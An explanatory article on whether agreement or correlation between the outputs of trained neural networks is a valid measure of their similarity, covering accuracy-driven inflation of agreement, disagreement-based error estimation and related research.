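# Whether correlation of model outputs is a valid measure of similarity between trained neural networks

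## What it means for two trained networks to be similar

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs the program on examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Two networks trained for the same task almost never end up with the same weights, but researchers often want to know how similar they are. The simplest way to find out is to run both on the same test and see how closely their outputs match. Researchers disagree about whether this is a valid measure of similarity, especially for very accurate networks.

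Take two image classifiers, programs that assign a category such as "cat" or "truck" to a photograph. Each is right on 99% of a set of 10,000 images, and the two give the same answer on 98% of the images. Are they alike? The figure sounds like a yes. But each classifier makes only 100 mistakes, so they can differ on at most 200 images, and 98% agreement is what results when they differ on all 200. It is the lowest figure that two such classifiers can reach. It also means that they have no mistake in common, since a single image that both got wrong would have pushed the number of disagreements below 200. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, proved the general rule: the share of items on which two classifiers disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. (An item is one test case, such as an image to classify or a question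 to answer.)

Real pairs tend to fall in the middle of the possible range. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained many pairs of image classifiers, using the same design for both members of a pair. They found that the two members disagreed about as often as either one was wrong, which is half the possible maximum. If that pattern holds at 99% accuracy, two classifiers of the same design should agree on about 99% of images, and the pair that agrees on 98% would be unusually dissimilar.

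### Networks, outputs and representations

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer according to its weights, producing a new list of numbers called activations. Each unit in the layer, called a neuron, produces one activation. A layer's activations for a given input are its representation of that input. Its representation of a whole test set can be written as a table with a row for each item and a column for each neuron.

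The last layer's output depends on the task. A network that predicts house prices outputs a single number. A classifier usually outputs a probability for each category, and its label is the category with the highest probability. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-category example to show that reducing probabilities to labels loses information. A network with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 and another with 0.51 and 0.49 give opposite labels, though they hardly differ. One with 0.99 and 0.01 gives the same label as one with 0.51 and 0.49, though their probabilities are far apart.

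Two networks can differ in their architecture (the number, size and kind of their layers and how these connect) or in their training data. Even if both are the same, the networks can differ in their random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Small differences in either can change which final weights training reaches, because a large network has many settings of its weights that fit the training data about equally well.

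Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained one architecture repeatedly and got about 92% accuracy every time. Two runs with different starting weights and a different order of examples disagreed on about 8% of the test images. When both were held fixed, disagreement fell to zero on ordinary processors. It was still 3.7% on graphics processors, which most researchers use for training, because those chips do not carry out the arithmetic in exactly the same way each time. Changing the training data adds surprisingly little disagreement. Jiang and colleagues trained the two networks in each pair on entirely separate halves of the data, and these pairs disagreed only somewhat more, relative to their error rate, than pairs that shared their data and differed in the seed.

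The effect of the random seed also depends on the size of the network. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) tracked language models (networks that predict the next piece of a text) during training. The probabilities predicted by models with different seeds first became more similar, then less similar. They later became more similar again only in the larger models.

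### Three ways to compare outputs

*Output agreement* is the share of items on which two networks give the same answer. *Agreement in correctness* is the share on which both are right or both are wrong, whatever their answers. The two measures differ when both networks get an item wrong but give different answers, which counts as agreement only under the second. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) start from agreement in correctness to compare the errors of networks and people.

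| Correct answer | Network A | Network B | Same answer? | Both right or both wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | cat | yes | yes |
| dog | dog | dog | yes | yes |
| horse | horse | deer | no | no |
| ship | truck | plane | no | yes |
| frog | bird | bird | yes | yes |

Output agreement here is three in five, or 60%, and agreement in correctness is four in five, or 80%. They differ because the networks give different wrong answers for the ship. Agreement in correctness is never lower than output agreement, since networks that give the same answer are either both right or both wrong. With only two categories, the two measures are always equal, because there is only one wrong answer for each input.

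*Output correlation* needs numerical outputs. It is the Pearson correlation, across items, between the numbers that the two networks produce. Writing aᵢ and bᵢ for their outputs on item i, and ā and b̄ for the averages,

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²].

The correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when the two sets of outputs rise and fall together, even if they are not equal. Suppose network A gives five images probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.45 of showing a cat, and network B gives each image exactly 0.50 more. The correlation is 1, but with a threshold of 0.5, A labels every image "not a cat" and B labels every image "cat", so output agreement is zero. If both networks instead give every image a probability above 0.5, they agree on every label even when one's probabilities fall as the other's rise. Geirhos and colleagues left Pearson correlation out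 of their comparison for this reason, citing older statistical work which had shown that it is not a suitable measure of agreement.

Researchers also use "correlation" more loosely than these definitions allow. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, mainly measures "correlation" as the rate at which two models give the same answer on questions that both get wrong. A claim that two networks' outputs correlate may therefore refer to any of several calculations, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

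### Behaving alike, working alike, failing together

People who ask whether two networks are similar want to know different things. Some want to know whether the networks behave alike, which output agreement measures directly. This matters to a hospital that replaces a diagnostic network with a retrained version, because patients whose data have not changed may get a different result. Accuracy is a poor guide to whether networks behave alike. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained networks that all scored about 76% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and any two of them still disagreed on about 15% of the images. They disagreed on about 45% of misclassified images, but also on about 6% of correctly classified ones.

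Others want to know whether the networks reach their answers by the same internal process. Geirhos and colleagues use two sorting algorithms to show how this differs from similar behaviour. Quicksort picks an element, divides the rest into smaller and larger elements, and repeats the process on each part, while mergesort sorts the two halves of the list separately and then merges them. Both produce the same output for every list, so comparing outputs could never reveal that the algorithms differ. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that similar output is necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy.

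A third concern is whether the networks will fail together. This matters to anyone who uses one network to check another, or who takes a vote among several in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Goel and colleagues point out that two models that are each right half the time may be wrong on completely different items. They may also be wrong on the same ones, so overall scores can't show whether models fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* describes a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions in one collection of tests, and on 99.87% of those questions they gave the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers would have exposed almost none of these errors.

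Whether the two classifiers with 98% agreement count as similar depends on which sense of similarity is meant. They give the same output on 49 images out of 50, which may or may not be enough, depending on the use. They never fail together, so one is always right when the other is wrong. Their agreement tells us very little about whether they work alike internally. Another pair, also 99% accurate, agrees on all 10,000 images. Its agreement is only two points higher, but it is useless as a safeguard against error because both networks make the same mistakes. For networks this accurate, output agreement must fall between 98% and 100%, so any difference it can show in how often they share mistakes is confined to that range.

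It makes little sense to call a measure of similarity valid or invalid without saying what it is for. A measure is valid for a question if its scores rise and fall with the property the question is about, and not with something else. Output agreement easily meets this standard for behaviour on a given set of items, but it is less reliable as evidence of a common mechanism. The choice of items matters even for behaviour, since two networks can match on a test merely because it is easy and then differ on unfamiliar inputs. The same standard applies to measures of inner workings. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) evaluates 24 such measures with six tests, each of which starts from an explicit statement of what should count as similar.

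### Functional and representational similarity

The standard vocabulary for comparing networks comes from *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of about fifty measures. *Functional similarity* is similarity in what networks output for the same inputs. *Representational similarity* is similarity in how they encode those inputs internally. Output agreement, output correlation and agreement in correctness are all functional measures. Whether networks fail on the same inputs is also a question of functional similarity, though it concerns only part of their behaviour.

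Comparing outputs and comparing activations require different tools because only outputs have a fixed meaning across networks. If the third output is the probability of "horse" in one network, it is also the probability of "horse" in the other, so the two values can be compared directly. The third neuron in a middle layer has no such counterpart, because reordering a layer's neurons, and rewiring the next layer to match, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. A representational measure therefore has to ignore the order of the neurons, and usually many other differences. Klabunde and colleagues note that such a measure, if applied to outputs, could treat two classifiers as equivalent even when they were certain of different categories.

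If two networks give clearly different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer, which turns the last representation into an answer, accounts for the whole difference. But networks with the same outputs may have quite different representations. For this reason, Klabunde and colleagues do not expect scores for output similarity and representational similarity to correlate in general, and they recommend using both.

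Goel and colleagues prefer comparing outputs to comparing activations, because outputs are easier to interpret and can be compared across architectures, even for commercial models whose weights are secret. The main objection is that accurate networks agree because both are usually right. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, says that overlap in responses "mostly restates accuracy". Geirhos and colleagues address this objection while still comparing outputs, by counting only the agreement in correctness beyond what the two accuracies would produce by chance. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, instead compare internal representations using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two representations arrange the same set of items.

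Shared errors may come from the test and not from anything the networks have in common. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 language models judged how pairs of sentences relate logically, and all 32 disagreed with the human answer on 38 items of one test. If their errors were independent, so that one model's mistake on an item did not change the chance of another's, the expected number of such items would be far below one. But some items are harder for every model, which alone can make errors cluster on those items.

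## The case for comparing outputs directly

The simplest argument for comparing outputs is that users see only the outputs. A doctor who consults a diagnostic network sees its diagnosis, and the network's activations affect the patient only through that diagnosis.

Outputs are also easy to obtain. A company that keeps its model's weights secret may still sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' programs send inputs and receive outputs. Anyone with access to two such models can send them the same questions and count the matching answers, even if their architectures differ. The count also doesn't depend on the order of a layer's neurons or, in many common designs, on their scale. In those designs, doubling all the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the model's answers.

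Another advantage of counting matching answers is that it does not require knowing the correct ones. Accuracy, agreement in correctness and any measure that corrects for accuracy all need labelled items, which may mean paying a pathologist to examine every image. Most practical uses of raw agreement depend on not needing these labels.

### Where raw agreement is the right quantity

Suppose a company retrains a classifier and wants to know whether the new version is worse. When the two versions give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so only inputs where they differ can change the accuracy. If they differ on 0.5% of inputs, accuracy cannot have fallen by more than half a percentage point. In symbols, if ρ is the rate of disagreement and Δ is the change in the error rate, then |Δ| ≤ ρ. This bound holds whether the versions agree because both are accurate or because they make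 the same mistakes, but adjusting ρ for accuracy would remove this guarantee.

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, uses this bound in a procedure for approving updates. The procedure first estimates ρ from unlabelled inputs. If ρ is below ε, the largest loss of accuracy the company will accept, the company can install the update without labelling anything. Otherwise, people label a sample of the inputs on which the versions disagree. The number of labels then grows in proportion to ρ²/ε², compared with ρ/ε² for a procedure that ignores the disagreements. Balachandran tested the procedure on 785 pairs of models and more than 14,000 simulated streams of inputs. It approved 56% of the harmless updates with no labels. Where it did need labels, the median was 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling inputs at random. The guarantee covers tasks in which the model's answer and the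 correct label determine the score, but not open-ended responses that a judge has to grade.

The same reasoning can give an upper limit on a network's error. If a simple model is wrong on at most 5% of inputs, and a large network disagrees with it on 2%, the large network is wrong on at most 7%. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) applies this by training a stand-in model whose error is easy to bound and which rarely disagrees with the large network.

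### Similar classifiers and reused test sets

Similarity also affects how long a test set stays useful. A test set is only a sample, so a classifier can score above its true accuracy by luck, and the more classifiers people try, the more likely it is that luck has raised the best score. Researchers have tested new classifiers on the same ImageNet images for years, which ought to have made the scores unreliable. Yet when researchers collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the classifiers that had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) proposes that this is partly because the classifiers are so similar.

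The argument starts from the usual calculation. Let p be the chance that one classifier's score misses its true accuracy by more than some margin. For k classifiers, the chance that at least one score is off by that much is at most k times p. This sum is accurate if the classifiers' scores are off on different test sets, but similar classifiers tend to have scores that are off on the same ones. A test set with too many images that one of them gets right also has too many that the other gets right, so the sum counts the same chance error more than once.

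To correct the sum, suppose that the first classifier's score is close to its true accuracy. If a second, similar classifier's score is far from its own true accuracy, the difference between the two scores must also be far from the true difference. The difference between the scores depends only on the images that exactly one classifier gets right, and there are few of these, so chance is unlikely to shift it much. The second classifier therefore adds much less than p to the total risk, and researchers can test more classifiers before the risk becomes unacceptable.

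Mania and colleagues measured the similarity of 66 ImageNet classifiers, counting two classifiers as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong, even if their wrong labels differed. Mean similarity across all 2,145 pairs was 0.85, compared with 0.62 for classifiers of the same accuracies with independent errors. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the images and all 66 were wrong on 4.7%. Mania and colleagues then calculated how many classifiers with 75.6% accuracy could be tested on 50,000 images with at most a 5% chance that any score would be off by more than one percentage point. The usual calculation allows 257,397, and accounting for a similarity of 0.85 allows about four times as many.

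This example supports raw agreement less directly than the software update does. The calculation uses the raw figure, but classifiers with independent errors would gain almost nothing from it, because the usual sum is already close to exact for them. The gain comes from the gap between 0.62 and 0.85. In a second experiment, on CIFAR-10, 20 networks from an automated search had a mean accuracy of 96.8% and a mean similarity of 97.5%, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. That gap of less than four points increased the number of networks that could safely be tested about tenfold.

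### Estimating error without labels

The rate at which two networks disagree can also be used to estimate how often they are wrong. In 2020 Nakkiran and Bansal reported that two networks trained on separate data disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that this nearly holds for two runs on the same data, which made the method practical. Researchers can train a network twice and use the rate of disagreement on unlabelled inputs to estimate its error rate. When Jiang and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, varying only the initial weights, the networks disagreed on 30.7% of the test images and were wrong on 33.7%.

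The match holds only on average across images. On some images the runs disagree more often than they are wrong, on others less often, and the differences roughly cancel. Jiang and colleagues proved that they cancel if the runs, taken together, are *calibrated*. For example, if a network is trained many times to tell cats from dogs, some share q of the runs will answer "cat" for any given photograph. The runs are calibrated if, among all the photographs for which that share is q, a fraction q show cats.

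On photographs for which 90% of runs answer "cat", two runs picked at random disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. If the runs are calibrated, 90% of these photographs show cats, and a random run gets those wrong 10% of the time. The other 10% show dogs, and a random run gets those wrong 90% of the time, so its overall error rate is also 18%. When a fraction q of runs answer "cat", the disagreement rate and the error rate both equal 2q(1 − q), so they are also equal on average over all photographs. They match because the correct labels are distributed like the answers of one more run.

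With more than two categories, calibration only needs to hold on average across them. If it holds only approximately, the gap between disagreement and error is at most a measure of the calibration error. For the CIFAR-10 networks above, this limit was 9.8 percentage points, and the actual gap was 3.0.

The main criticism is that the method is circular. As Kirsch and Gal (2022) pointed out in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, checking calibration on new data requires the labels that the method was meant to do without, and anyone who has the labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged this in the final version of their paper. Kirsch and Gal also found that networks calibrated on familiar data may not stay calibrated elsewhere. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on both CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which adds ImageNet photographs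 of the same categories. Calibration was worse on CINIC-10, and on both datasets it was worse when they included images on which the networks disagreed more, so the guarantee is weakest where a user most needs it. The criticism undermines the explanation for why disagreement tracks error, and with it any confidence that the pattern will hold on a new kind of data. It does less damage to the observation itself, since in their experiments error still rose almost linearly with disagreement.

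Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a method that needs neither calibration nor networks of the same architecture. Earlier researchers had plotted classifiers' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data, such as newly collected photographs or images with artificial fog. The points often lie close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b,

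where Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, merely stretches the scale near 0 and 1. Baek and colleagues plotted the output agreement of pairs of networks in the same way and found that whenever accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, with nearly the same a and b. Since agreement needs no labels, a user can estimate a and b from agreement and then convert a network's known accuracy on familiar data into a prediction for the shifted data.

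On eight shifts where the lines appeared, the average error of these predictions ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points. Treating agreement as accuracy gave errors of 2.6 to 9.0 points. There was no clear line for wildlife photographs from new cameras or for tissue images from a new hospital (Camelyon17), and there the predictions were off by about five points. A user can detect this problem in advance, because the line is also missing from the agreement data. Baek and colleagues could not explain why the two lines coincide. The lines coincided only for neural networks, not for older classifiers such as random forests.

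The agreement method has had mixed results in later tests. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared it with nine other methods on 29 shifted data sets, using 1,444 trained networks. Each method's score measured how well it ranked the networks by accuracy, from 1 for a perfect ranking to −1 for a reversed one. The agreement method scored above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 data sets, more than any other method, and reached 0.996 on a re-collected version of ImageNet. On Camelyon17 it scored −0.637, so the networks it ranked higher tended to be less accurate.

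It also did badly, at 0.162, on a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair. Most blond people in the training images are women, and the networks learn to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. Yu and colleagues suggest that this overconfidence makes the prediction methods fail. A method based on agreement has difficulty here because networks that have all learned the same shortcut will agree even when they are wrong.

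Language models have the same problem. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed students' difficulties in 100 items from mathematics tutoring sessions. On the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.755 and 0.781 with one another but only between 0.524 and 0.597 with the consensus of human raters. Judging the diagnoses only by how well the models agreed with one another would have overestimated their reliability. Disagreement can still help identify errors. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) have a second model process the first model's answer without generating one of its own. On tests of reasoning, factual recall and mathematics, the resulting signals identified wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did. If a question has a single correct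 answer, disagreement between two models means that at least one is wrong, but agreement does not guarantee that either is right.

### Do two training procedures find the same functions?

A more ambitious use of outputs is to infer that two training procedures are equivalent because they produce networks that give the same answers. The best-known example is *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020), which compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with random sampling. SGD, the standard way of training a network, adjusts the weights in many small steps, each based on a few training examples. Random sampling chooses the weights at random and keeps the network only if it classifies every training example correctly. The chance that a network kept this way computes a particular function is that function's Bayesian posterior probability.

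Sampling random weights until they fit 10,000 training images would take too long, so the researchers estimated these probabilities with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes the outputs of extremely wide networks with random weights. In their main experiment, the task was to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection as even or odd. They defined a function as one way of labelling 100 test images, which gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. They then trained a million networks with SGD, drew a million samples from the Gaussian process, and counted how often each function appeared.

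For the most common functions, the two frequencies typically differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average function has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the draws from the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues concluded that networks do well on new data mainly because most of the weight settings that fit the training data compute simple, accurate functions, rather than because of anything special about SGD.

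This result correlates the probabilities that two procedures will produce each function, so each data point is a whole function. Output correlation instead compares two particular networks, with one data point per test item. High correlation between function probabilities does not imply that individual networks agree. Suppose that two procedures produce the same ten functions, each with probability one in ten. The procedures match perfectly, yet a network from the first will compute the same function as a network from the second only one time in ten. Even networks that give the same labels to 100 images may work differently internally.

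The paper's figures only partly support an objection critics have raised in online discussions, that the Gaussian process predicts less well than the network and so its resemblance to the network cannot explain the network's success. On the handwritten digits, the Gaussian process did slightly better, with an average test error of 1.61% against 1.88% for the SGD networks. On a small set of radar measurements of the upper atmosphere, it did worse, with an error of 5.41% against 4.59% for networks trained with Adam, a variant of SGD.

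If the two sets of probabilities were identical, the average errors would be too, so a difference in either direction proves that the match is imperfect. An imperfect match is compatible with the claim by Mingard and colleagues that the posterior accounts for most of the pattern and the choice of training method produces smaller differences. A factor of ten is small on a scale that covers 30 powers of ten, but differences of that size could still make one procedure somewhat more accurate than the other.

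A more serious doubt is whether the match extends to harder tasks. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a forum post, argues that it probably does not. Fitting a Gaussian process to the training data does not change what the intermediate neurons compute, whereas in an ordinary network they learn to respond to useful features such as curves or parts of objects. In the discussion below the post, the author cites a study of a related approximation, the neural tangent kernel, which treats training as a small adjustment around the initial weights. It was less accurate than the trained network by 0.5% on handwritten digits, 13% on CIFAR images and 18% on part of ImageNet. The larger gaps are hard to dismiss as minor, but they may not apply to the Gaussian process that Mingard and colleagues used, which is a different approximation. Even on the digits, the two behaved differently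 in their experiments, where the functions that the kernel found accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD networks.

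## Why accurate networks agree even when their errors are unrelated

Two accurate networks agree most of the time because both are usually right, even if they have nothing in common except the task. This matters to anyone who takes agreement as a sign that two networks work alike or will fail together.

The simplest example is an answer key. Baek and colleagues remark that a classifier's agreement with a perfect classifier is just its accuracy, so a network that is right on 99% of images agrees with a list of the correct labels on 99% of them. The list has no layers or weights, and it contains no mistakes for the network to share. Yet the network would agree less often, on about 98% of images, with a second 99% accurate network whose errors were independent of its own.

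### Numerical outputs

Suppose that two networks predict house prices. Each prediction is the true price t plus an error:

a = t + e₁ and b = t + e₂.

*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) defines the error the other way round, as the true value minus the prediction, but reversing the sign of both errors doesn't change the correlation between them.

Let V be the variance of the true prices, meaning their average squared distance from the mean, and let E be the variance of each network's errors. Assume for now that the errors are uncorrelated with the true price, and let r be the correlation between the two networks' errors. The covariance of the predictions is then the sum of four terms. The true price contributes V, the two terms that pair the price with an error are zero, and the two errors together contribute rE. Each network's predictions have variance V + E. The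 Pearson correlation is the covariance divided by this variance, so

output correlation = (V + rE) / (V + E).

Let V be 1 and E be 0.01, so that a typical error is a tenth of the typical spread in prices. If r is −1, one network overestimates each price by exactly as much as the other underestimates it, apart from any constant offset, and the output correlation is 0.99/1.01, or 0.980. If the errors are uncorrelated, it is 1/1.01, or 0.990. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 1. The output correlation therefore varies by only 0.02 over the full range of r, and mismeasuring it by 0.001 would change an estimate of r calculated from it by about 0.1.

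The result also depends on which houses are in the test. On a street where the true prices vary no more than the errors do, V is 0.01, and the same errors give very different output correlations:

| Correlation between the errors | Output correlation, varied houses (V = 1) | Output correlation, similar houses (V = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.980 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The outputs of two networks with uncorrelated errors could therefore have a correlation of 0.99 on one set of houses and 0.5 on another, even though the networks and the size of their errors stay the same.

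The assumption that errors are uncorrelated with the true price is often false. A network that cannot predict prices perfectly tends to make predictions too close to the average, so it underestimates the most expensive houses and overestimates the cheapest. Even if errors are correlated with the true price, two networks whose predictions each have a positive correlation of c with the true prices must have a correlation of at least 2c² − 1 with each other. In the example with varied houses, c is about 0.995, which again gives a minimum of 0.98. The same limit applies to the probabilities that two classifiers give for "cat" across a set of images, if the true value is 1 for a cat and 0 for anything else.

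### Labels that are right or wrong

For classifiers, the argument needs only counting. Let e₁ and e₂ be the two error rates, and let b be the share of items that both classifiers get wrong. Subtracting both error rates from 1 removes the shared mistakes twice, so the share of items that both get right is 1 − e₁ − e₂ + b. Adding the share that both get wrong gives

agreement in correctness = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2b.

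Only b depends on whether the classifiers fail together. The rest comes from their accuracies. If their errors are independent, b is e₁ times e₂. Writing p₁ and p₂ for the accuracies, expected agreement in correctness is then

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Geirhos and colleagues use this formula as their null model, the level of agreement they would expect if agreement between two networks depended only on their accuracies. Mania and colleagues had used the same formula a year earlier for their ImageNet classifiers.

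Accuracy also sets limits on what agreement can be. The shared mistakes b cannot exceed the smaller of the two error rates, so agreement in correctness is at most 1 − |p₁ − p₂|. Its minimum, as Geirhos and colleagues show, is |p₁ + p₂ − 1|. For two classifiers of equal accuracy, these formulas give:

| Accuracy of both | Lowest possible agreement in correctness | Expected with independent errors | Highest possible |
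|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 80% | 82% | 100% |
| 99% | 98% | 98.02% | 100% |

If two classifiers are each 99% accurate and their errors are independent, their agreement is close to the lowest possible at that accuracy. On 10,000 images, they would share one mistake on average, and sharing none would barely lower their agreement. For numerical outputs, uncorrelated errors instead give a value in the middle of the range.

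When two classifiers differ in accuracy, their agreement in correctness has an upper limit below 100%. If one has 99% accuracy and the other 80%, they must be both right or both wrong on between 79% and 81% of inputs. They reach 81% only if the weaker one is wrong everywhere the stronger one is. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) found that the larger the accuracy gap between two ImageNet classifiers, the less often the weaker one was right on an image that the stronger one got wrong. An unequal pair may therefore have a low agreement score even though the weaker network shares nearly all of the stronger one's mistakes.

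Low accuracy, like high accuracy, inflates agreement in correctness. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and counted an answer as correct only if it named the shape. Two networks from the VGG family, a standard design, were each right on 12% of these images. If their errors were independent, they would still agree in correctness on 79% of the images, because both would be wrong on most of them.

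### Several ways to be wrong

Output agreement avoids this inflation at low accuracy, because two networks that are both wrong may give different answers. Its expected value under independence is

p₁p₂ + m(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

where m is the chance that two wrong answers to the same item match. With only two options m is 1. For multiple-choice questions, Goel and colleagues assume that an independent model is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options, so with k options m is 1/(k − 1). When models write their own answers, the number of possible wrong answers is so large that m is close to zero.

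| Accuracy of both | 2 options | 4 options | 10 options | Free-form answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 27.8% | 25.0% |
| 90% | 82.0% | 81.3% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| 99% | 98.02% | 98.01% | 98.01% | 98.01% |

Adding answer options halves the expected agreement between networks that are right half the time, but it makes almost no difference for accurate networks, because nearly all of their agreement comes from items that both get right.

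The assumption that wrong answers are equally likely is doubtful for images. A network that misclassifies a wolf is more likely to call it a dog than a truck, which raises m. Goel and colleagues adopt the assumption because the order of options in a multiple-choice test is arbitrary. Option B on one question is unrelated to option B on the next, so a model's general preference for B is little help in predicting which wrong answers it will choose. For accurate networks, the assumption has little effect on expected agreement. At 99% accuracy, raising m from 0 to 1 adds only a hundredth of a percentage point.

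Comparing full probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. Goel and colleagues rejected the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, as a measure of similarity. Accurate models score as closer together because they put most of their probability on the correct answers.

### How researchers have made the argument

Geirhos and colleagues write that two highly accurate observers "will necessarily agree on many trials by chance alone". "Chance" here means only that the observers' accuracies are enough to account for the agreement, although neither observer is guessing. They criticise an earlier comparison of people and networks because its measure of consistency rose automatically with accuracy. Klabunde and colleagues describe the same problem as a restriction of range, because in practice two very accurate models cannot disagree much. Goel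 and colleagues argue that a measure of similarity should not give accurate pairs higher scores merely because they have less room to disagree.

Designers of ensembles, groups of networks that combine their predictions, look for networks that disagree, but inaccurate networks disagree more simply because they make more mistakes. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) reports accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90% for three network designs trained on CIFAR-10. If errors were independent and all wrong labels equally likely, two networks of the weakest design would disagree on about 58% of images, two of the middle design on 49%, and two of the best on 19%. The weakest design would therefore look the most diverse if judged by raw disagreement.

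Fort and colleagues therefore divided disagreement by the error rate and plotted the result against accuracy, so that readers could compare networks that were about equally good. *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification* (2020) also divides by the error rate, because otherwise random predictions would count as the most diverse.

### What the bias affects

Raw agreement is still a valid description of behaviour, but it is biased as evidence of shared failure or shared structure (features, algorithms or biases that the networks have in common because of how they were built and trained).

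Geirhos and colleagues refer to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that a correlation between two things implies a causal link between them, though perhaps an indirect one. For two accurate networks, the correct answers can be that link, because training pushed both networks towards the same labels. The networks can match those labels for different reasons.

High accuracy may itself be evidence that two networks share structure. There may well be only a few ways to classify 99% of photographs correctly, in which case two networks that do so have probably learned similar features. But their accuracies already guarantee that they agree on at least 98% of the photographs, so observing 98% agreement adds no further support. If anything, it counts slightly against shared structure, because it means the networks never misclassify the same photograph.

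This bias is most misleading when someone compares pairs of different accuracy. Suppose the two classifiers in one pair are each 99% accurate and share no mistakes, while those in another pair are each 90% accurate and share 80% of their mistakes. Agreement in correctness is 98% for the first pair and 96% (1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 2 × 0.08) for the second. Someone who wanted networks that could check each other and picked the pair with lower agreement would get the pair that shares most of its mistakes.

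Rankings of real networks by agreement can follow accuracy almost as closely. Jiang and colleagues trained networks in pairs, varying the width, depth and other settings from pair to pair but keeping them the same within each pair. They then compared the disagreement within each pair with the error rate of one of its members. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was generally above 0.85. At that value, if there are no ties, two randomly chosen pairs have a better than 92% chance of appearing in the same order in both rankings.

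The match was looser when Jiang and colleagues separated the networks trained with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, from those trained without it. Tau fell to around 0.6, which means the order matched in about 80% of cases. The match should also be looser for pairs of networks with different architectures, since Baek and colleagues note that agreement between such networks does not generally equal their accuracy.

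If all the pairs have the same accuracies, the bias disappears from the ranking. The term 1 − e₁ − e₂ is then constant, so agreement in correctness rises only with the share of common mistakes. Similarly, when V and E are fixed, output correlation rises only with r. The comparison can still be imprecise when mistakes are few. On a test of 100 images, two classifiers with 99% accuracy make about one mistake each, so the result depends on whether they misclassify the same image.

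Agreement can vary more on harder items. Geirhos and colleagues recommend tests on which accuracy is neither perfect nor at chance level. Their networks were right on about 96% of ordinary photographs, and two networks with that accuracy must be both right or both wrong on at least 92% of them. On silhouettes, which are black shapes with no detail inside the outline, average accuracy was 54%, so the same measure of agreement can range from 8% to 100%. However, similarity on silhouettes may not carry over to photographs. Mixing easy and hard items can also make errors coincide when the networks have nothing special in common.

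The objection is also weaker for networks that still make many mistakes. The ImageNet classifiers that Mania and colleagues compared had an average accuracy of 75.6%, so a typical pair could have been both right or both wrong on anywhere from about 51% to 100% of images. The actual average was 85%, which means that two classifiers were both wrong on about 17% of images, roughly three times as many as independent errors would produce.

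Low agreement between accurate networks is still informative, because high accuracy cannot cause it. Geirhos and colleagues argue that if two systems share no more errors than expected from their accuracies, they are not using the same strategy. That isn't certain, because two networks could rely on the same features and still classify borderline inputs differently, as retrained copies of a single network often do.

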